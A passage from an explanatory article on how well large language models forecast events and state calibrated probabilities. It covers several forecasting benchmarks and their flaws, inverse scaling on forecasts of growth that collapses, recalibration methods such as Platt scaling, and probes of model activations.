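which is about 0.001 for ten bins and 1,367 questions. The ensemble's 0.002 is therefore close to the best that anyone could expect, and its lead over Grok's 0.003 could easily be luck. Liptay and colleagues give confidence intervals for differences in Brier score but not for the two components.

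FutureSearch runs this benchmark and also won it. It wrote the questions, built the search tool and the scaffold, and offers the winning forecaster to customers. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster's better accuracy and calibration may reflect overfitting to these questions. This affects the top row much more than the comparison between the other four, which FutureSearch did not develop. (FutureSearch has since released a third edition, Bench to the Future 3, with newer models.)

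Two other weaknesses affect every row. The search tool ranks pages by a live Google search and then drops those outside the frozen collection, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, a page that became prominent because of later events can rise to the top. The outcomes also came from an automated system, and an expert who checked 100 of them for Bosse and colleagues found four wrong. FutureSearch later removed questions that seemed at risk of having wrong outcomes, but any remaining errors make a confident, correct forecast look like a bad mistake.

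### KalshiBench and a misread prompt

KalshiBench appears to show a much larger separation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five leading models of the time 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, each with its resolution rules. The questions resolved in October and November 2025. Accuracy varied only from 64% to 69%, while ECE varied from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that calibration and accuracy are largely decoupled, and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

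Much of this range probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The models were supposed to answer "yes" or "no" and then give their confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so it was evidently giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Nel scored the numbers as probabilities of "yes", so a confident "no" counted as a confident "yes".

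GPT-5.2's numbers averaged 80%, but 40% of the events happened, which accounts for its ECE of almost 0.40. However, 65% of its answers were right, so if the numbers were its confidence in those answers, it was overconfident by 15 points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 also seem to have given their confidence in their answers, rather than the probability of the event, on many questions. DeepSeek, for instance, gave 257 numbers of 50% or more but answered "yes" only 96 times. Claude mostly gave the probability of the event, as instructed.

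If every number is converted into confidence in the more likely outcome, average confidence exceeds accuracy by about 5 points for Claude and by 9 to 16 points for the others. Claude still has the highest accuracy and the smallest gap. DeepSeek has the lowest accuracy and the second smallest gap, which resembles Grok's position in BTF-2. However, 300 questions are too few to distinguish 64% accuracy from 67%. The conclusion about reasoning rests mainly on GPT-5.2, whose score suffered most from the misreading, and Nel did not test the same model without extended reasoning.

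### FOReCAst and its crowd-based target

The benchmark FOReCAst is often a poor guide to current models because it tested old ones. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 questions from Metaculus and ran thirteen models on part of them. The oldest was GPT-2, from 2019, and the newest was OLMo-2, with seven billion parameters and training data up to December 2023. They found no consistent correlation between accuracy and calibration. For example, GPT-2 XL got 67% of its yes/no questions right, compared with 64% for a version of BLOOM, but had a worse calibration penalty (0.45, compared with 0.32).

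This penalty does not measure calibration in the usual sense. Yuan and colleagues call it a Brier score, but it compares the model's confidence with a target based on the last forecast by Metaculus users. If the users gave a probability $P$ to the outcome that occurred, the target is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{\ln P - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}.$$

The target is 0.5 when the users were at 50%, but only 0.73 when they were certain and right. A model that was equally certain and right would receive a penalty of 0.07.

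The yes/no results do not clearly show that accuracy and penalty are uncorrelated either. Across the thirteen models, the correlation is −0.84, so the more accurate models tended to have lower penalties. But it falls to −0.2 without two versions of OLMo that got less than a quarter of their questions right. The models also answered different numbers of questions, from 145 to 401, so these data are weak evidence for either view.

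### One model on two kinds of scientific question

A larger and more recent study compares the same models across tasks. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions and used them to test six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. One advance was a finding that certain drugs strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. The model picked which of four approaches would achieve this in a multiple-choice question, and said whether someone would show the result by December 2025 in a yes/no question.

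On multiple-choice questions about advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 got 79.2% right, and its ECE on this kind of question was 0.033. On the yes/no questions it got 49.1% right, less than the 57% it would have got by always answering "no". All six models were overconfident on the yes/no questions, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 was thus well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but badly calibrated on yes/no questions about the same advances, so a single calibration score would be misleading.

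On the multiple-choice task, the more accurate models were mostly also better calibrated. The two most accurate, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022. The other four got between 43% and 59% right and had ECEs of at least 0.2. This is partly the effect that Yang, Zhang and colleagues described, in which ECE is lower for the more accurate of two equally confident models.

The yes/no results may not reflect forecasting ability alone. Many of the questions describe altered versions of real findings, for which the correct answer is "no". GPT-5.4 was only about one point more accurate on advances from before its training cutoff than on later ones, even though its training data could have included the earlier ones. The difference would probably be larger if the questions mainly tested knowledge of what would happen. When people and GPT-4o had the same background material, people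 answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, so it is possible to answer the questions with some success. However, that comparison covered only 100 advances in AI, and many had already happened by the time the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told participants to skip any they recognized, but could not rule out that some answers came from memory.

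## Stronger models with worse forecasts of growth that collapses

More capable models usually forecast better, even when they are poorly calibrated. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes an exception. Some quantities, such as cases in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble, grow faster and faster until the growth suddenly stops. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of how large these quantities would be some months later.

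Researchers call this inverse scaling, meaning that models do worse on a task as they get larger or more capable. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gathered 11 earlier cases through a public contest. One suspected cause was that models tended to repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. The new case differs because the stronger models seem to fail as a result of being good at spotting trends.

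### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

A model can forecast a quantity by giving quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Merrill and colleagues asked models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. If the forecasts are calibrated, 90% of outcomes fall below the 90th percentile.

Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. If $q$ is the forecast for the quantile at level $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is

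$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 for each unit the forecast is too high and 0.9 for each unit it is too low. Suppose an outbreak has died down to 100 cases a week. A 90th percentile forecast of 1,000 gets a penalty of 0.1 × 900 = 90, and a forecast of 10,000 gets 990.

The forecast of 10,000 cases a week may have been reasonable. If the outbreak had grown to that level, the forecast of 1,000 would have received a penalty of 8,100 and the forecast of 10,000 no penalty. If that growth and the collapse are the only two possible outcomes, 10,000 is the better forecast whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing.

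The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole forecast. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

where the second term is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most $z$?", added up over every possible threshold $z$. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. Lower is better.

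A yes/no question uses only one of these thresholds. Suppose two forecasts have the same 10th percentile, 50, and differ only in their 90th percentiles, 1,000 and 10,000. Both give a 90% chance that the outcome will exceed 50. If the outcome is 100, both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, but the second has a much worse CRPS.

### From a strategy game to measles

The first test used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete for land and cities. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the test. Computer players play to turn 60, and the forecasting model reads a report of each civilization's history so far. It then forecasts quantities such as territory and treasury at seven later turns, from 90 to 270. The outcomes come from continuing the game, and they cannot have been in any model's training data. The models made almost no errors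 on questions about the report itself, so misreading does not explain their bad forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the rank correlation between this index and accuracy measured by CRPS. A positive number means more capable models forecast better. Each correlation covers 26 to 30 models.

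| Data | How far ahead | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv | 30 turns | +0.67 | not given |
| FreeCiv | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | up to 210 steps | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
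| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, 1,339 series | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, 1,339 series | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

In the game, the reversal was clearest for treasuries (a correlation of −0.46 at the longest horizon), which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. Stronger models were slightly better at forecasting the number of known technologies (+0.22), which cannot fall. Treasury was the only one of the six quantities whose correlation was statistically significant by itself.

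The researchers simulated epidemics to find the cause. In the standard model, each day brings $\beta SI/N$ new infections and $\gamma I$ recoveries, where $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $I$ the number infected and $N$ the population. While nearly everyone is susceptible, the number infected is multiplied by about $1+\beta-\gamma$ every day. With $\beta = 0.375$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, both within the range the researchers used, growth is 22.5% a day. At that rate, infections would multiply by about 3 × 10¹⁸ in 210 days, but the simulated populations had at most a million people. The models saw only 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers. A simulated public-health intervention then cut transmission by 30% to 70%.

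The stronger models did better on the control series, which grew in a straight line before a similar drop. They also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70), so a collapse alone does not produce the reversal. Merrill and colleagues did not run the opposite control, in which fast growth continues. Extrapolating the trend should work well there, as the positive correlations at the shortest horizons in the game and the measles data suggest.

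That missing control matters because growth ended in every simulated epidemic, and the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had ended in them too. A forecaster who rightly gave growth a 20% chance of continuing would be penalized for a high 90th percentile every time.

This objection applies less to the measles data, which cover every usable US season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and not only the severe ones. But *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, acknowledges that these seasons are still selected. Outbreaks had to reach a certain size to be included, and the researchers used the complete season to choose a starting point before the peak.

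The measles result also depends on a few models. Without the three Mistral models, two of which were the same model under different names, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20. The FreeCiv result, however, holds when any one company's models are removed, and it becomes stronger when each family of closely related models counts only once.

### Better calibrated, with a worse score

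The pinball losses show that stronger models did worse relative to weaker models at the 90th percentile as the horizon grew. In FreeCiv, on the four quantities that often fall, the correlation for that percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. Stronger models raised their 90th percentile to follow the trend and left their 10th percentile where it was.

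The models' 90th percentiles were usually too low. In FreeCiv at the longest horizon, only 61% of outcomes fell below the average model's 90th percentile, compared with 90% for a calibrated forecaster. For measles at 16 weeks, the figure was 21%. The stronger models came closer to 90% in both cases (correlations of +0.53 and +0.54), so they were better calibrated at this quantile, but they scored worse on it.

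Calibration measures how often a forecast is too high, while pinball loss also measures by how much. If 1,000 people catch measles in a week, a 90th percentile that is too low can add at most 900 to the loss, because the forecast cannot go below zero. The loss from one that is too high has no limit, so a few forecasts in the millions can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases.

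The result may therefore depend on the scale, and scoring the logarithms of the numbers might well weaken the reversal. In the outbreak example, taking base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual case counts would reduce the penalties for the two 90th percentiles from 90 and 990 to 0.1 and 0.2. Raw numbers are better for a user whose losses grow in proportion to the error, such as someone buying vaccine doses.

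By Brier score, however, stronger models did better on FreeCiv's yes/no questions (a correlation of +0.45). Those questions were separate from the ones with quantile forecasts, so Merrill and colleagues also converted the quantile forecasts into probabilities that each quantity would exceed its typical value. The correlation between model strength and performance on these same forecasts was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

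Stronger models had better Brier scores for measles at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. CRPS adds up the Brier scores over every threshold, so the stronger models' worse CRPS must come almost entirely from levels that few outbreaks reached. A hospital that wants to know whether cases will exceed its capacity should probably still use the stronger model. But if it plans directly for the model's 90th percentile, an occasional absurd forecast could be very expensive.

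### Scale and post-training in Llama 3.1

Models from different companies differ in much more than capability. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. They used the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter sizes, each before post-training ("base") and after it ("instruct"). All four forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with steady linear growth.

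Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers had each model continue a bare list of numbers ten times per series and calculated CRPS from the continuations. The table shows the results for forecasts 210 steps ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

| Version | Epidemics, median CRPS | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear growth, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
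| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Scale made the forecasts worse even without post-training: the larger base model's median error was more than three times the smaller one's. Post-training hardly changed the smaller model's median error, but it raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics. It raised the larger model's median error 34-fold, and the CRPS at least tenfold on 63% of the epidemics. Post-training did not cause a tenfold increase on any epidemic at sixteen steps ahead. Neither scale nor post-training did much harm to forecasts of linear growth.

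Post-training made GPT-4 much less calibrated but not less accurate. Here it made Llama less accurate as well, although the task was an odd one for a chat model. Continuing an unexplained list of numbers is close to what a base model learns to do, and post-training moves a model away from it. Merrill and colleagues say they cannot show the same interaction between scale and post-training when a model answers a question with quantiles. They also cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta does not release the intermediate versions.

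### Telling the model what the numbers are

A model might forecast better if it knows that it is looking at an epidemic or a hyperinflation. The models had the background knowledge to recognize the hyperinflations. Merrill and colleagues asked four of them what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 cases, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis.

A model could have that knowledge and still fail to use it in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 received Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989 with a brief description of the kind of data. It wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty. But following the trend...", and then gave medians about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. Such medians are harder to defend than a high 90th percentile. A 10% chance that growth continues can justify a 90th percentile on the trend line,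 but a median there implies a chance of at least 50%.

Naming the data in the prompt changed nothing for hyperinflation, removed the reversal for house prices, and moved the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. But the COVID-19 prompt gave the country and the starting date, so models trained after the pandemic may have recalled what happened next from their training data.

The measles test avoids most of this problem because the added sentence identified the numbers only as data on a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. At 20 weeks, the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08, so most of the reversal disappeared. At 12 weeks, it weakened only from −0.49 to −0.39.

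In a matched comparison in the later paper, however, Lee and colleagues found that 85.5% of measles outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles without a label and 91.8% with one. For a calibrated forecaster, the share would be at most 25%. The label seems to have lowered the forecasts, which prevents some enormous overshoots but makes the more common error, forecasting too few cases, even more frequent.

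A general warning that the trend might not continue helped with house prices but did not help with COVID-19 and did little for hyperinflation.

Influenza showed no reversal. Across 50 recent US series, the correlation was +0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues explain that influenza grows less explosively than measles, so forecasts have less room to overshoot. This fits their account of the cause, but it also means the finding does not apply to epidemics in general.

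Another possible explanation is that the models had too little time to think. The researchers set reasoning to the lowest available level for everything except FreeCiv, where models ran on their default settings. But in FreeCiv the reversal was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned (−0.56) than among all 28 (−0.42), though with so few models the difference could be chance. The researchers also gave three strong models extended reasoning on part of the measles data, and the models' scores at the longest horizons barely changed. More reasoning does not seem to fix the problem, though a full test would need to include the other models.

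### Newer models

The later paper, from November 2026, tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and did not reproduce the reversal. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.59 for quantities in FreeCiv, and it was positive at every horizon. For simulated epidemics it was +0.75, or +0.67 when the question added a vaccination campaign. The paper does not cite the May study or explain the difference.

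The forecasts still had serious faults. In FreeCiv at the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles. No model beat a simple baseline that added the average changes from other games to the current values, and the best model's error was nearly six times the baseline's. The baseline had an advantage, because the models were given data from only one game, which didn't show how much civilizations usually grow after turn 60.

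The new FreeCiv test was easier on stronger models in at least one way, because it did not include forecasts of treasuries. Lee and colleagues reported in their June paper that about half of treasury outcomes at the two longest horizons fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, so treasuries were where forecasts were most often far too high. The new test also ended at turn 210 instead of 270, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the different result, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210. The researchers also changed the scoring. They compared each forecast with 1,000 replays of the game instead of one outcome, and they rescaled each type of quantity before averaging.

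The epidemic test changed even more. In May the models saw an unlabelled list of rising numbers. In November they were told that the numbers described an epidemic among 5,000 people, and were given the transmission rate and how long infections last. A capable model can use this to work out roughly when the disease will run out of people to infect. Lee and colleagues did the same with the standard epidemic equations, and only seven of the 24 models made better forecasts than the equations did.

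The newer models don't fully explain the change. Nine models appear in both studies, and among these the correlation for the November epidemics is still positive, at about +0.4. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more capable models forecast better among the older ones too when the prompt explains why growth will end. Nobody seems to have published a test of the newest models on the treasury questions and unlabelled series from May.

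## Correcting a model's probabilities without retraining it

If the events that a model calls 70% likely happen 80% of the time, the simplest remedy is to leave the model alone and write 80% wherever it says 70%. Forecaster B, in the example of 100 events, could do this from a table of past frequencies because it used only two numbers. Most models use many, with few outcomes for each, so forecasters usually fit a smooth curve. The standard one is Platt scaling, which turns a forecast $p$ into a corrected forecast $p'$:

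$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p) + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the formula raises the odds to the power $a$ and multiplies the result by $e^b$. For example, if $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, because its odds rise from 2.33 to 1 to $2.33^{1.5} = 3.56$ to 1. The table gives more examples.

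| Original forecast | $a = 1.5$, $b = 0$ | $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ | $a = 1$, $b = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 78% | 60% | 59% |
| 95% | 99% | 81% | 92% |

A value of $a$ above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. A negative $b$ lowers them all. With two options and $b = 0$, this is the same as applying a temperature of $1/a$, so the temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used to correct their model corresponds to $a = 0.4$. Forecasters normally choose $a$ and $b$ by finding the pair of values with the best log score on questions that have already resolved.

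### Better calibration with the same ranking

Platt scaling multiplies every forecast's logit by the same positive $a$, adds the same $b$, and converts the result back to a probability. These steps keep the forecasts in the same order, so they cannot change AUC, which depends only on that order. They also cannot change the resolution term in Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, because that term depends on how often events with the same forecast happened, regardless of the forecast's value. Any change in the Brier score therefore has to come from miscalibration.

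Dai and colleagues tried this on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities from 0.104 to 0.034 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while the AUC stayed at 0.723. Their version scales the probability itself instead of its logit, which also preserves the order. Platt scaling separates calibration from discrimination more cleanly than the comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, because it changes only the reported probabilities, whereas post-training changed the whole model.

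The correction raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% from 79.9% to 82.7%. Shifting the probabilities can move forecasts across 50% without changing their order, so this crude measure of accuracy partly reflects calibration.

Of the events, 17% happened, and forecasting that base rate for every event would have given a Brier score of 0.141. Before the correction, Claude's score was worse than this, although it had some ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

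### Gains for tournament bots and the AIA Forecaster

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts by the bots in its tournaments from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvement on yes/no questions is large for a correction of this kind. When the BTF-2 agents did their own research, perfect recalibration would have improved the worst agent's Brier score by only 0.012.

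Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists recalibration among the methods used by winning bots, along with averaging several forecasts and capping extreme ones. Unlike Platt scaling, a cap turns different forecasts into ties. With a cap of 97%, forecasts of 98% and 99.9% both become 97%, which sacrifices a little discrimination but limits the penalty when a very confident forecast is wrong.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built with Platt scaling as its last step. Ten agents first research each question separately. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $a = \sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). Alur and colleagues took this value of $a$ from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid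 fitting it to their test questions.

They also tried fitting the correction to data, either the other questions in the same test or a different benchmark. The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions. Isotonic regression, the alternative in the second row, fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve.

| Correction | Preset $a$ | Fitted to the same question set | Fitted to another question set |
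|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The score without correction was 0.1140, so Platt scaling improved it by between 0.004 and 0.007. The gain from the preset value may be slightly overstated, because the uncorrected score matches the simple average of the ten agents, while the supervisor alone reaches 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's work, as the system's headline result does, the scaling itself improved the score by about 0.005.

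The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110 on these questions, so Platt scaling moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead of them. Both differences are too small to mean much.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Scaling hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and forecasts already near 0% or 100% have little room to improve.

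### When to push forecasts outward

Alur and colleagues think their forecasts need to be moved closer to 0% or 100% because language models hedge. They say a model may give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, or stop at 95% for a certainty because something unexpected might happen. They suspect RLHF causes this, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that RLHF made other models' token probabilities too extreme. Dai and colleagues also found that stated forecasts were overconfident.

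Averaging can explain the pattern even if no forecaster hedges. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each find a different, independent piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and get 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. That average would be right if both forecasters had found the same evidence. In this simple model, the best value of $a$ for an average of $n$ forecasts is 1 when all the forecasters have the same evidence and $n$ when each has independent evidence.

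A result for human forecasters in the same paper supports this explanation. The best value of $a$ for the median superforecaster forecast was 1.72, almost exactly the value Alur and colleagues used for their system, and RLHF cannot explain the result for humans.

The method of averaging matters too. The plain average of 99% and 60% is 79.5%, but averaging their logits gives 92%. A plain average therefore tends to need a larger adjustment away from 50% than an average of logits.

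Sometimes an average needs pulling inward instead. Kevin Murphy (not the meteorologist) considers this case in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). His system runs the same model five times on each question, and he treats the differences between runs as noise. If the logits of $K$ runs scatter around the right value with variance $\sigma^2$, and right values vary around zero from question to question with variance $\tau^2$, the best estimate is the average logit multiplied by

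$$\frac{K\tau^2}{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With five runs and $\sigma = \tau$, this turns an average of 70% into 67%. If $\sigma$ is three times $\tau$, it gives 58%. The two arguments lead to opposite adjustments because they are based on different explanations of why runs disagree. A more extreme forecast is justified if the runs found different evidence, and a more cautious one if they differ at random. Murphy found that shrinking towards 50% helped on 113 Metaculus questions, but that the best amount of shrinkage on ForecastBench was none.

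Basing the correction on resolved questions is safer. The average Brier score falls only if the observed frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. For example, moving forecasts from 70% to 78% helps if those events happen more than 74% of the time and hurts if they happen less often.

### A separate correction for each source

A single $a$ and $b$ may suit some kinds of question and not others. ForecastBench draws on nine sources, and some have extreme base rates. A tenfold rise in a country's conflict events almost never happens, for instance, while share prices rise about as often as they fall. Kevin Murphy reports that his model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on temperature data. His system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, therefore adds an offset $\delta_s$ for each source $s$:

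$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s .$$

When fitting, he adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets. This keeps a source with few resolved questions close to the common correction unless its data strongly support a different one.

This version preserves the order of forecasts within a source but can change it between sources. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, an offset of 0.5 raises a 40% forecast from one source to 52%, while an offset of −0.5 lowers a 45% forecast from another to 33%. The correction can therefore improve discrimination over the whole set of questions, because it uses how often events from each source happen, which the original forecasts may have ignored.

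Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions with 791 resolution dates, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. He reports the benchmark's index, $100\,(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, where higher is better. The full system searches the web and keeps a running summary of its evidence with a current probability. Recalibration raised its index from 73.4 to 73.8, with or without the offsets, but the gain was not statistically significant. A simpler system answers a single prompt without searching, but is given market prices and base rates. Ordinary Platt scaling had no effect on this system, while the version with offsets raised its index from 65.3 to 68.0.

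Hierarchical calibration provided a significant gain only for the simpler system, though the abstract reports the gain without that qualification. Even for that system, the correction mostly reversed a loss caused by showing the model the base rates. On questions from datasets, seeing them had lowered the model's index from 59.8 to 51.9, and the correction raised it to 56.9. Submitting the base rates unchanged would have scored 58.3.

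### A small model that reads the question

Dai and colleagues let the correction depend on the question itself. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a one-billion-parameter language model based on Llama 3.2. It takes the question and another model's forecast as input and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities for the event. It works with any model that can state a probability, including models whose internals are not public.

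The building block is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of 7 points and the second of 20. The mean serves as the corrected forecast and the spread as a measure of how unsure the calibrator is about it. (The actual output mixes five Beta distributions, which allows several peaks when opinion is divided.)

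The calibrator cannot learn the spread from outcomes alone, since both distributions get the same log score. The researchers therefore also train it to match human forecasts. For Metaculus, they use the histogram of individual users' forecasts. Polymarket has only a price, so they use the histogram of prices over the market's life, which measures how much opinion moved, not how much people disagreed.

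They collected 11,355 resolved questions and split them by date. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 that resolved before April 2025, and used another 1,917 that resolved between April and July to select the best versions and fit the ordinary corrections. The test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training cutoff. The last row for each Qwen model shows a forecaster fine-tuned from that model.

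| Model | Forecast | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | As stated | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| | Beta-Bernoulli | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B | As stated | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| | Beta-Bernoulli | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.046 |
| | Fine-tuned forecaster | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.046 |
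| Qwen3-8B | As stated | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| | Beta-Bernoulli | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.050 |
| | Fine-tuned forecaster | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.084 |

Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator improved AUC, because it can treat two forecasts of 30% differently if the questions differ. But the improvement was modest. For Claude, Platt scaling alone achieved four fifths of the reduction in Brier score. Without another model's forecast to start from, the calibrator had a Brier score of 0.140, about the same as always forecasting 17%. Training on human forecasts as well as outcomes accounted for 0.003 of Claude's improvement.

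Averaging ten runs of Qwen3-32B gave an AUC of 0.700, higher than the calibrator's 0.686, but the average was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.097. The baselines did not include an obvious alternative, averaging ten runs and then applying Platt scaling.

The calibrator also beat both fine-tuned forecasters. It had some advantage because it was trained on questions from the same two platforms as the test, while the forecasters were trained largely or entirely on questions generated from news articles. Isotonic regression alone improved the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's score from 0.157 to 0.139, close to the calibrator's 0.137, so most of the gap between that forecaster and the calibrator came from the forecaster's miscalibration on these questions. Applying the calibrator to the fine-tuned forecasters improved their scores to 0.136 and 0.132.

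The human crowd's Brier score of 0.061 was far better than any other in the table. The comparison seems unfair to the models, since prices over a market's life include some from shortly before the outcome.

Dai and colleagues also report that the calibrator's spread predicts large errors better than the models' stated confidence does. Some of this follows from the formula. A Beta distribution with mean $m$ has a variance of

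$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1},$$

and $m(1-m)$ is the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast of $m$. The variance would therefore tend to rise with the error even if $\alpha+\beta$ were the same for every question. A better test would compare wide and narrow distributions with the same mean.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Another way to get better probabilities is to estimate them from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of relying on its words. A small classifier that reads these activations is called a probe. In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues at the companies Goodfire and Eternis trained probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out right (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). The questions ask for a short answer, such as a name, so confidence here means the probability that the answer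 is correct.

The main model studied was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a fine-tuned forecaster. On 3,020 answers to the test questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The AUC was practically the same, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. On this model, the probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a simple rescaling of the stated confidence might have done as well.

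The evidence is stronger for two general models that the researchers left unchanged.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

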